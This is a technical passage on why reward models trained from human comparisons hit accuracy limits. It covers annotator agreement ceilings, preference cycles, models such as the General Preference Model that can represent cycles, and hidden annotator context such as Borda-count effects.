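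Asking an annotator the same questions repeatedly can't remove a systematic contradiction between its answers. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six language models what a user would pay for flights, apartments and hotels, and what price change would make two offers equally attractive. The average answers to the two kinds of question conflicted, so no single set of values could reproduce them. The study collected prices rather than labels on chatbot answers, but a reward model is similarly hard to fit whenever an AI annotator's choices don't come from one underlying score.

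### From agreement to an accuracy ceiling

The agreement rate limits how well any model can predict labels it has not seen. Suppose annotators are interchangeable, meaning that each label on a comparison is an independent draw with the same probabilities. Let p be the probability that a label favours the more popular answer, so p is at least 1/2. The best model always picks the more popular answer and is right with probability p. Its average accuracy over all comparisons is the accuracy ceiling, C.

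Two annotators agree if both pick the more popular answer or both pick the other one, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². Now let d = 2p − 1, the lead of the more popular answer. It is 0 when annotators are evenly split and 1 when they are unanimous. The best model is then right with probability (1 + d)/2, and two annotators agree with probability (1 + d²)/2. Averaging over all comparisons gives

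C = (1 + mean of d)/2 and A = (1 + mean of d²)/2,

where A is the overall agreement rate. Since d lies between 0 and 1, d² is never larger than d, so C is at least A. The square of an average is also never larger than the average of the squares, so the mean of d is at most √(2A − 1). Therefore

A ≤ C ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1))/2.

The ceiling equals A if each comparison either gets the same answer from all annotators or splits them evenly. It reaches the upper limit if the more popular answer leads by the same margin in every comparison.

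| Agreement | Mix that gives the lowest ceiling | Lowest ceiling | Mix that gives the highest ceiling | Highest ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 26% clear, 74% coin flips | 63% | Every comparison splits 75.5 to 24.5 | 75.5% |
| 72.6% | 45% clear, 55% coin flips | 72.6% | Every comparison splits 83.6 to 16.4 | 83.6% |

If two annotators agree 63% of the time because 26% of comparisons are clear and the other 74% are coin flips, the best model gets all of the clear comparisons and half of the coin flips right, so its accuracy is 26% + 37% = 63%. If they agree 63% of the time because every comparison is equally ambiguous, the best model's accuracy is 75.5%.

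Majority votes help to show how disagreement is spread across comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues found that using the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If every comparison were either clear or a coin flip, a majority vote would not raise agreement, because labellers would already be unanimous on the clear ones and the majority of three coin flips is still random. If every comparison instead split labellers 83 to 17, a three-person majority would match another person's label 78% of the time. The observed 77% is close to that, so the ceiling on reward model accuracy for these summaries is probably nearer 83% than 72%.

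The same formula applies to one person's repeated choices. If people repeat their choices 68% of the time, even a perfect model of each person's tastes could predict their next choice only 68% to 80% of the time. If ties account for many of the changed answers, as estimated above, the range is about 83% to 91%. Personalised reward models would remove the errors that come from stable differences between people, but not the errors that come from people changing their own answers.

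### Why Anthropic's 63% is a weak basis for a ceiling

The formula assumes that annotators are interchangeable, but the 63% is the agreement rate between two different groups, crowdworkers and researchers. Suppose each group were unanimous on every comparison, but the two groups preferred different answers 37% of the time. A model could then predict every crowdworker's label, so the 75.5% upper limit would be wrong. The lower limit of 63% would still hold, because a model could reach it by copying the researchers' labels.

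Researchers and paid annotators can differ in exactly this way. Ziegler and colleagues measured how often two people picked the same text as the best of four, where chance gives 25%:

| Task | Two labellers | Author and labeller | Two authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most positive continuation of a story | 38% | 44% | 62% |
| Best summary | 46% | 38% | 61% |

If the labellers shared the authors' tastes but chose more randomly, the rate at which labellers agree with authors should fall between the rate among labellers and the rate among authors. It does for story continuations. For summaries it is the lowest of the three, which suggests that the labellers were looking for something different, although the 5-point margin of error leaves some doubt.

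Stiennon and colleagues, whose team overlapped with Ziegler's, trained their labellers, showed them cases where they disagreed with the researchers, and dismissed the lowest performers. On one subset of summaries, labellers then agreed with researchers 77% (±2) of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% (±4) of the time. These rates give no sign that labellers and researchers wanted different things. Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers follow their own intuitions, so they had less reason to expect crowdworkers to agree with researchers this often.

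Random choices must still explain part of the low agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. Bai and colleagues' largest reward model learned from the crowdworkers' labels, yet it agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. If the crowdworkers had consistent but different preferences, a model that copied them perfectly would agree with the researchers exactly as often as the crowdworkers did. The model's small advantage makes sense if it averaged out some of the randomness in individual labels and learned preferences that both groups shared.

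The sample had only 320 comparisons, which gives a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so the upper limit on the ceiling could be anywhere between 70% and 80%. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

### What the ceiling does and does not limit

InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices of labellers who had supplied training data, almost exactly the 72.6% rate at which those labellers agreed with each other. A model can exceed that agreement rate, which measures how well one labeller's choice predicts another's, because it doesn't have to reproduce the randomness in a labeller's choices. The maximum accuracy could be as high as 83.6%, about 11 points above what these models achieved.

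OpenAssistant's model was right on 69% of Anthropic's held-out comparisons, which is between the ceiling's lower and upper limits of 63% and 75.5%. No model can beat the ceiling except by luck, so the ceiling must be at least about 69%. If the 63% is accurate, the comparisons therefore can't all be either clear or coin flips.

Dsouza and Kovatchev's students relabelled examples from the same dataset, which gives another estimate from annotators who all belong to one group. Agreement of 66% to 72% implies that a model could predict at most about 78% to 83% of labels correctly. Combined with Anthropic's figure, this suggests that any model would get at least 17% to 25% of fresh labels wrong. More than half of the network's 31% error rate on held-out data would then be unavoidable. This holds only if the original crowdworkers were about as unpredictable as the students, which nobody has tested.

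None of this limits training accuracy. A lookup table can fit every label it has seen, including those chosen at random, and Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models came close to doing so after several epochs. OpenAssistant's network reached 74% training accuracy, just under the 75.5% ceiling, but the ceiling did not itself prevent a higher score. It matters only because the network memorised so little and relied on general rules, which cannot predict an annotator's random choices.

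### Training on comparisons with more or less agreement

When annotators are evenly split on a comparison, a label is as likely to favour one answer as the other, so a reward model learns nothing from the label about what people generally prefer. Training only on comparisons that annotators agree about might therefore work better. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) tested this in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using the summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected.

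Gooding and Mansoor kept only comparisons that more than one annotator had judged. In one, 22 annotators split 11 to 11 between two summaries of a post about a road trip. In another, all 22 preferred the same summary of a post about dating a married man. They built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a balanced mix of agreement levels, and a random sample. They then trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested all four models on 1,267 other comparisons.

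The model trained on the mixed set was the most accurate and learned fastest. The one trained on low-agreement comparisons was clearly the worst. Gooding and Mansoor also checked how well the scores matched experts' ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship:

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
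|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mixed agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor's explanation is that annotators agree when one summary is obviously worse, so a model trained only on such pairs learns to spot obvious faults. Closer pairs can teach it subtler qualities, such as whether a summary picks out the important points. When they used the reward models to train a small language model to summarize, the mixed set again gave the best results and the low-agreement set the worst, measured by overlap with human-written summaries.

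The advantage of mixed over high agreement is less certain than the harm from low agreement. Gooding and Mansoor note that their random set had nearly the same spread of agreement as the mixed set, yet the models trained on them had correlations with factual consistency of 0.69 and 0.35. Agreement levels can hardly explain that gap, so it probably reflects which comparisons each set contained, or chance variation in training. Differences of similar size between the high-agreement and mixed sets could have the same cause. But the low-agreement model came last in accuracy and on every measure in the table.

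Low-agreement comparisons can still be useful in training, even though training only on them gives poor results. Stiennon and colleagues found that labels in which annotators had little confidence were less useful than confident ones, but that leaving them out still made the reward model less accurate. Excluding the workers who agreed least with others did not help either. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* reports that training only on high-agreement examples brought no meaningful improvement for simulated bodies learning to stand, walk and run. A large number of labels can teach a network which kind of answer people prefer, even when the labels split 60 to 40.

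## Preferences that form cycles

Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has an intransitive preference, and no set of scores can reproduce it. The reward margins r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) always add up to zero, so they can't all be positive. A reward model will therefore fail to fit at least one of the three labels, however large it is and however long it trains.

When three preferences form a cycle and each pair has one label, a reward model tends towards equal scores rather than fitting two of the three labels. Equal scores give the lowest average loss, 0.69 per comparison. Margins of 1, 1 and −2 would fit two labels but raise the average loss to 0.92, because the loss on the third label rises by more than the combined drop on the other two. When the scores are nearly equal, small random variations in training determine which labels count as right.

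### Three annotators and nine votes

A group can form a cycle even if none of its members has one. Suppose three annotators each have a consistent ranking of three answers and vote on every pair:

| Annotator's ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | A | B | C |

The ranking A, B, C matches five of the nine votes, and no other ranking matches more. A model that predicts each pair separately follows the majority and matches six. A model that also takes the annotator's identity as input matches all nine. A single score therefore misses four votes, one because of the cycle and three because the annotators disagree.

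Annotators can also disagree without creating a cycle. If two annotators rank the answers A, B, C and the third ranks them C, B, A, every pair again splits two to one, but the single ranking A, B, C matches 6 of the 9 votes, as many as a model that predicts each pair separately can match.

The three-annotator cycle is also the worst case for people with consistent rankings. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the shares of votes for the three statements add up to at most 2, and the smallest share is at most two thirds. A single score can contradict the weakest majority and match the other two. Compared with matching all three majorities, it then disagrees with at most an extra third of the votes on that one pair, or an extra ninth of the votes on all three pairs.

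### Whether one person's preferences can be cyclic

The psychologist Amos Tversky reported in 1969 that some people systematically form cycles when they choose between gambles constructed for the purpose. A rule that can produce such cycles is a lexicographic semi-order, in which a person compares options on one attribute and uses a second attribute only if the difference on the first is too small. Suppose gamble A offers a 30% chance of $5.00, B a 35% chance of $4.75 and C a 40% chance of $4.50. Someone who picks the better chance of winning when the chances differ by at least 10 points, and the larger prize otherwise, prefers A to B and B to C, but C to A. An annotator who picks the more accurate answer when the difference is obvious, and the shorter one otherwise, could form a cycle in the same way.

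*Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) reports that Tversky's conclusion remained controversial because the statistical analysis did not allow each participant to have a different true order of preference. People don't always repeat their choices, so Tversky defined preferring A to B as choosing A more than half the time. Under that definition, a person's preferences can form a cycle even if their ranking is consistent at any given moment. For example, someone who holds each of the three rankings in the table a third of the time chooses A over B two-thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A.

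Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober made this objection in *Transitivity of preferences* (2011). They reanalysed Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found many of them consistent with a mixture of transitive rankings. They argued that there was still no unambiguous evidence that any individual's preferences were intransitive.

Their mixture model predicts that the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A add up to at most 2, for the same reason that the annotators' vote shares do. According to *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, which uses an equivalent inequality, choices among up to five options fit the mixture model if and only if every set of three options meets this condition. The person with three equally common rankings has a total of exactly 2. Someone who made each of the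 three choices 73% of the time would have a total of 2.19, which no mixture of rankings could produce.

Later experiments haven't settled the matter. *Risky Decision Making* (2016) reports that recent attempts to replicate Tversky's study did not find the same intransitive pattern. But in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor reviewed six replications using a model in which people compare gambles attribute by attribute. They found that many participants predictably violated Tversky's probabilistic version of transitivity. A mixture of rankings can also violate that version, so this doesn't refute Regenwetter and colleagues, but predicting which people will violate it is some evidence for the attribute-by-attribute model.

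The dispute matters less for reward models than for psychology, because a dataset contains labels rather than states of mind. Birnbaum (2011) points out in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* that Regenwetter and colleagues assume a person draws a ranking at random for each choice. Under that assumption, three labels from the person with three equally common rankings would form a cycle a third of the time. When they did, a reward model could not fit all three, even though each ranking the person drew was transitive.

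Such contradictions seem to be fairly rare when people compare things they know well. In *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, 94 students compared their own motives in pairs and could call two motives equally important. On average, 4% of each student's sets of three motives violated transitivity, and about 60% of students had no violations. Of the 27 possible answer patterns for a set of three, 14 violate transitivity, so random answers would do so 52% of the time. People may well be less consistent about chatbot answers, which are often hard to tell apart.

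### How often majorities form cycles

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, assume that every annotator has a consistent ranking of the answers. They require only that a reward model give the higher score to the answer most annotators prefer in each pair. They prove that, if no pair is tied, such a reward model exists exactly when the majority preferences form no cycle.

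Any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking sets of three is enough. For example, suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. If most annotators also prefer C to A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If most prefer A to C, then A, C and D form one.

Three answers can be ranked in six ways. Liu and colleagues randomly drew the proportion of annotators with each ranking and found that about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. They also prove that the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where n is the number of answers and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, so a cycle becomes almost certain as n grows. This holds even if some answers are moderately more popular than others.

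If three annotators each pick a ranking at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or 5.6%, produce a cycle on any given set of three answers. A hundred answers contain 33 sets of three with no answer in common, and cycles occur independently in these sets. The probability of at least one cycle among the hundred answers is therefore at least 84%.

Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models are fundamentally incapable of fully capturing human preferences. The word "fully" matters, because one cycle among a hundred answers rules out a perfect reward model but hardly affects accuracy. If 6% of sets of three answers form cycles, and each cycle makes a reward model mispredict at most an extra ninth of that set's votes, the model mispredicts less than an extra 0.7% of votes overall. Majority cycles also require close votes, since the three majorities can average at most two thirds of the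 vote.

### A model that can represent cycles

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose the General Preference Model, which gives each answer a list of numbers (an embedding) instead of one score. In the simplest version the list has two numbers. If answer A has (a₁, a₂) and answer B has (b₁, b₂), then

s(A over B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁,

and the logistic function turns s into the probability of choosing A. Swapping the answers changes only the sign of s, a property known as skew-symmetry, so the probabilities of choosing A and choosing B add up to 1. If the second number is 1 for every answer, s becomes a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley–Terry model.

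Each answer's two numbers can also be read as its position on a plane. Answer A then beats B whenever B is less than half a turn anticlockwise from A, as seen from the origin. Three answers spaced evenly around a circle form a cycle, with each one beating the next. If the circle has a radius of 1, each score is sin 120° = 0.87, which gives a probability of 70%. Shrinking the radius to 0.89 gives a probability of two thirds, which matches the majorities in the three-annotator example. But the model still predicts only one probability per pair, so it matches only six of the nine votes in that example.

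Longer lists add more planes, and the total score is the sum of the scores from each plane. Zhang and colleagues prove that 2k numbers per answer are enough to represent any pattern of pairwise probabilities among k answers. A network that processes both answers together can also represent cycles, but it would need 120 passes to compare 16 candidates with one another, while the General Preference Model needs 16, one per candidate. The network's output may also depend on which answer comes first.

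To test the model on cycles, Zhang and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a dataset with several answers to each prompt and separate ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They selected answers for which switching the criterion from pair to pair made the labels form a cycle. They then trained both kinds of model from the same two-billion-parameter language model:

| Criteria in the cycle | Bradley–Terry accuracy | General Preference Model accuracy |
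|---|---|---|
| Honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness | 62.4% | 100% |
| Instruction following, truthfulness, helpfulness | 61.6% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, helpfulness | 50.0% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, truthfulness | 62.9% | 100% |

A model that gives each response a single score can match at most 66.7% of the labels in cycles of three. Three of the four Bradley–Terry results are within about 5 points of that limit, and the fourth is 50.0%. Zhang and colleagues describe the results as close to random guessing, which is true only of the 50.0%.

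The 100% figure is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues tested the model on the same dataset they trained it on, though they say the pairs were different. It also isn't clear how a model could work out the last label of a cycle from the other two, which if anything suggest the opposite label. The result is better evidence that the model can represent cycles than that it can predict them.

The cycles appear only because the criterion changes between pairs and the model isn't given the criterion for each pair. They are not evidence that people's preferences are cyclic, since the ratings on each criterion are ordinary numbers and cannot form a cycle. If the model were given the criterion, one score per criterion would fit every label.

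### Results on ordinary comparisons

Zhang and colleagues also trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 ordinary comparisons and tested them on RewardBench. When both started from a two-billion-parameter model, the best General Preference Model scored 82.3% and Bradley–Terry scored 74.9%. With eight billion parameters, the scores were 91.9% and 90.6%. Cycles probably don't explain most of this gain. A larger network that gives each response a single score still can't represent a cycle, so if cycles were the main cause of Bradley–Terry's lower score, the gap should not have shrunk so much.

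The gains were less clear when the preference models were used to train a language model. After three rounds of training with the two-billion-parameter preference models, a language model trained with the General Preference Model beat a reference model in 45.6% of comparisons, against 42.1% with Bradley–Terry. But its answers were longer, and after a correction for length it did worse, winning 36.1% against 40.0%.

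*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies a weakness in the General Preference Model. When the model represents each answer with two numbers, no answer can beat every member of a cycle, because the answers it beats must all lie within half a turn of it, while a cycle goes all the way round. With more numbers, an answer can beat every member of some cycles, but however many numbers are used, there are other cycles for which this is impossible. This matters for rejection sampling, which needs only the best answer. A cycle among worse answers does no harm there if the model can still identify the best one.

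Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model adds an ordinary score to the cyclic one:

s(A over B) = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic score(A, B).

The idea comes from a theorem that any skew-symmetric score splits uniquely into a transitive part and a cyclic part. Suppose the scores are 2 for A over B, 2 for B over C and 1 for A over C. Averaging each answer's scores against all three answers, with 0 against itself, gives A a value of 1, B 0 and C −1. The differences between these values are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C. Subtracting them from the original scores leaves +1, +1 and −1, which is a pure cycle. A set of preferences can therefore have a cyclic part even when a single ranking gets every pair right.

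Huang and colleagues tested the hybrid model and the General Preference Model on sets of four UltraFeedback answers, in which three answers form a cycle and the fourth beats all three. Accuracy first rose from about 50% to 75% as the models learned to recognise the winner, then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. The hybrid finished the first stage sooner and reached a higher final accuracy. A model that gives each answer a single score could have matched at most five of the six pairwise labels, or 83%.

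On ordinary data the differences were small. Huang and colleagues trained every model themselves and tested them on RewardBench 2:

| Starting model | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 55.9% | 55.3–56.4% | 57.1–57.6% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 70.1% | 69.7–70.1% | 70.7–71.0% |

The ranges cover models with different numbers of dimensions. The hybrid's advantage over Bradley–Terry is less than 1 point with the larger model. Removing components meant to help the hybrid changed its average by between −1.1 and +0.6 points, so an advantage this small could easily come from design details or chance.

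The cyclic part of a trained hybrid model also does not show how cyclic the preferences are. The model separates cyclic from transitive preferences as intended only if its embeddings average to zero, and in one trained model they averaged about 0.13 and −0.51. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part may have absorbed some of the transitive preferences.

### Cycles in language models' judgements

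Cycles are easier to measure in AI annotators than in people, because a researcher can ask a language model about every pair. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (*LFQA-HP-1M*, 2026) had three models judge long answers to questions that had at least three answers. GPT-4o formed cycles in 4.7% of cases, Llama 4 in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 in 15.3%. Jahan et al. treated a set of three answers as untestable if one answer won both its comparisons, because the third comparison could not complete a cycle. A judge choosing at random would form a cycle in 25% of all sets of three, or 50% of the testable ones.

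Jahan and colleagues give no cycle rate for people, although their dataset contains 1.3 million human preferences. Most of these preferences couldn't be used to measure one. The largest source consists of preferences inferred from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. A comment counts as better than another if it was posted later but has a higher score. Since every comment has a single score, these labels can't form a cycle.

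More capable models tend to form fewer cycles. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the probability of a cycle across 20 models, measured on Quora questions. Position bias, the tendency to favour an option because it comes first or second, explains part of this correlation. Without the six most biased models, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant.

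Position bias and random error don't explain all cycles. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026), seven open-weight models compared 50 items in each of four categories: jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. The researchers varied the wording and order of the questions. If a model chooses from one noisy ranking and usually picks A over B and B over C, it should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models broke this rule more than noise could explain, even when wording and order stayed the same. For example, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

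Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of several Bradley–Terry rankings, which resemble the rankings of the three annotators but all belong to one model. The mixture usually predicted choices on unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking, and it improved predictions most on the moral dilemmas and half-lives. Human answers to the moral dilemmas also split into several rankings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, favored children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, favored doctors and executives.

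A model can have several rankings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two of its population rankings and 41st in its main one, which looks like confusion about a fact. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that errors shared across related comparisons could look like extra rankings. But if a mixture of rankings explains an AI annotator's cycles, those cycles have the same structure as majority cycles among people, and a single score averages over the rankings in the same way.

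### How much misfit cycles can explain

A preference cycle needs at least three answers to the same prompt. Anthropic's workers chose between two answers at each turn, so cycles explain none of the 26% of Anthropic's comparisons that OpenAssistant's second network failed to fit.

Cyclic preferences could still make fitting harder if the cycle is among qualities that answers to different prompts share. Suppose people tend to prefer cautious answers to detailed ones, detailed answers to friendly ones, and friendly answers to cautious ones. A network that gives each quality a fixed value can't reproduce all three tendencies, so it will miss many labels on at least one kind of pair. A perfect fit would still be possible, unlike with a cycle among answers, because the network could memorise those labels individually.

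If such cycles were common, models that can represent them should predict ordinary comparisons clearly better than Bradley–Terry does. At eight billion parameters, the best results from Zhang and colleagues and from Huang and colleagues were only about 1 point better. This evidence is rough because both groups measured accuracy on benchmarks and trained on different comparisons from Anthropic's, but it suggests that shared-feature cycles explain only a small part of the 26%.

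Datasets with three or more answers per prompt can contain real cycles if people judge each pair separately, but not if all the labels for a prompt come from one annotator's ranking or from ratings on a single criterion. A cycle of three answers makes only one of its three labels impossible to fit, so cycle rates between 4.7% and 15.3% would make at most 1.6% to 5.1% of the labels impossible to fit. If annotators chose at random between the answers in every pair, a quarter of the sets of three answers would form cycles, and giving each answer its own score could still fit all but about 8% of the labels.

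## Judgements that depend on context the model cannot see

Suppose 60% of annotators always choose the shorter of two good answers and 40% always choose the longer one. Each annotator is perfectly consistent, but the reward model's input includes only the prompt and the answers, not who the annotator was. The most the model can learn is that the shorter answer wins 60% of the time, so it scores that answer about 0.4 higher (ln(0.6/0.4)). It then gets 40% of new labels wrong, all of them from annotators who prefer longer answers.

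If the developer adds the annotator's name to the input, the model can learn which people like long answers, and its error rate on their new comparisons falls to zero. Without the name, the model has to memorise the 40% to fit them during training.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the missing information "hidden context". The term covers the annotator's identity, the criterion the annotator applied, and anything the annotator could see but the model couldn't. It also covers momentary errors of judgement, which the paper treats as a random number added to the value of each answer. This definition is so broad that hidden context explains all unpredictability in labels. It is more useful to ask how many errors would disappear if developers gave the model the context they can record, such as names and instructions.

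Some missing context can be inferred from the text. Anthropic's workers judged helpfulness in one part of the dataset and harmfulness in the other, and the reward model isn't shown which part a comparison comes from. But Siththaranjan and colleagues found that their models could infer it from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness part tried to provoke bad behaviour. So to study a hidden criterion, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite criterion, which meant the prompt no longer revealed which one applied. Confusion between the two criteria therefore probably explains little of the 26% of Anthropic's comparisons that OpenAssistant's network failed to fit.

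### How ordinary training combines conflicting preferences

With only two kinds of answer, the model sides with the majority. With three or more, it may not. An example from Siththaranjan and colleagues has three groups of annotators, who value three answers as follows:

| Share of annotators | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
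| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Each annotator picks the answer they value more, so A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average probability of winning against all the answers, including itself (counted as a half). The reward model therefore puts B first, although A has more than twice the average value and a majority prefers it to each of the others.

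The proof uses the fact that, at the lowest loss, the model predicts the same number of wins for each answer as the answer actually has. If each pair is compared equally often, A wins 1.2 of its 2 comparisons on average, B wins 1.3 and C wins 0.5. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted wins, so the scores must rank the answers in the same order as these totals. B's score is about 0.15 above A's, and A's is about 1.03 above C's.

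This ranking also contradicts more labels than necessary. Ranking the answers B, A, C contradicts 60% of the labels comparing A with B, 40% of those comparing A with C and 10% of those comparing B with C, an average of 37%. Ranking them A, B, C would contradict only 30%. Training leads to the extra errors because it minimises the logistic loss, which also depends on how well the scores match B's large lead over C. Hidden context can therefore cause errors that even a model with one score per answer could have avoided.

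The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of answers is compared equally often, and that each answer's score can be adjusted separately. In most preference datasets an answer appears only once, so the result applies at best approximately, to kinds of answer that share features. Ranking by Borda count also gives the same order as ranking by average value if hidden context adds independent random variation with the same distribution to every answer's value.

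When people's preferences differ, the ranking can depend on which answers the developer chose to compare. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally large groups. One group values three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other values them at 3, 9 and 4. If the third answer makes up 2% of the alternatives in the dataset, the second answer ranks highest. If the third answer makes up 4%, the first ranks highest, although nobody's preferences have changed. The paper analyses direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but it notes that similar conclusions hold for reward models.

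Training can also favour answers that nobody likes much. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average value but win about 50.3% of comparisons against each alternative, so they rank first. *The Sign Estimator* describes the general problem as giving weak or uncertain preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

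No method can reliably recover average values from comparisons alone. Suppose answer A is worth 0 to everyone. If B is worth 3 to half the annotators and −1 to the rest, its average value is 1. If B is instead worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, its average is −1. In both cases half the labels favour B. A developer might not want to maximise the average, because it gives the most weight to people with extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous.

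### Models that predict a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should predict a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. In one version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability of choosing A over B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the model predicts that A wins 76% of the time. If both standard deviations are 3, it predicts 59%. A second version spreads probability over ten fixed scores.

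They measure hidden context with r², the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers' means. The rest is spread within individual answers. They trained seven-billion-parameter models on Anthropic's prompts and answers, partly relabelled as described above:

| Training labels | Accuracy on helpfulness | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
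| Helpfulness only | 72.6% | 52.4% | 0.89 |
| Harmlessness only | 49.5% | 3.7% | 0.77 |
| Both, with the criterion hidden | 68.2% | 25.1% | 0.53 |

The first two results columns come from ordinary reward models, and r² comes from the version with a mean and standard deviation. As expected, r² was much lower when the criterion was hidden. The spread also helped avoid harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving such answers. When the researchers ranked answers by the 1st percentile of the ten-score model's distribution instead of the mean, the harmful answer ranked higher for 13.4% of jailbreaks instead of 32.1%, and accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%.

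However, predicting a spread did not make the model much better at predicting labels. The mean-and-standard-deviation model was 68.4% accurate on helpfulness, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. Knowing that annotators disagree about an answer doesn't help to predict a label unless you also know which view the annotator holds. The r² also can't distinguish lasting differences between annotators from random choices, because both produce the same kind of labels.

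### Why single labels don't reveal groups of annotators

A 60–40 split can arise in several ways. The table shows how often annotators would disagree in three of them, and how often a model would be wrong if it knew the annotator:

| Annotators | Two annotators disagree | One annotator contradicts an earlier choice | Errors if the model knows the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% always choose short, 40% always choose long | 48% | 0% | 0% |
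| Everyone chooses short 60% of the time | 48% | 48% | 40% |
| 20% always choose short, 80% choose at random | 48% | 40% | 40% |

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish such cases, however many labels there are. Repeated judgements can tell these three cases apart because they show how much of the disagreement is lasting. But they can't distinguish people who have no preference from people whose preference keeps changing. Making that distinction requires letting annotators decline to choose.

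The last row also shows that lasting differences between annotators don't always cause avoidable errors. Some annotators have a firm preference and others have none, but short is at least as good a guess as long for all of them. If q is an annotator's probability of choosing short, the error rate when the annotator is unknown is min(mean(q), 1 − mean(q)). When the annotator is known, it is the mean of min(q, 1 − q). Knowing the annotator reduces errors only if some annotators are more likely to choose short and others are more likely to choose long.

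*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) shows that the problem remains even when researchers can vary the answers as they like. It assumes that each person weighs known features of an answer, such as length, and gives one label. If half the population likes length and the other half dislikes it equally strongly, the labels for every pair split evenly, just as they would if nobody cared about length.

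Asking each person to choose the best of three answers removes this ambiguity. Suppose the answers are short, medium and long, and each step up in length raises the score by 2 for half the population and lowers it by 2 for the rest. Then 44% choose short, 12% medium and 44% long, whereas people who don't care about length would choose each a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem that, with enough people and enough variety in the answers, such choices identify the whole distribution of preferences.

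If a dataset does record which labels came from the same person, their method can search for groups of annotators without the groups being defined in advance. It starts with several models, one for each group. It then alternates between estimating how likely each annotator is to belong to each group and retraining each model with more weight on the annotators who fit its group.

### Reasons annotators disagree

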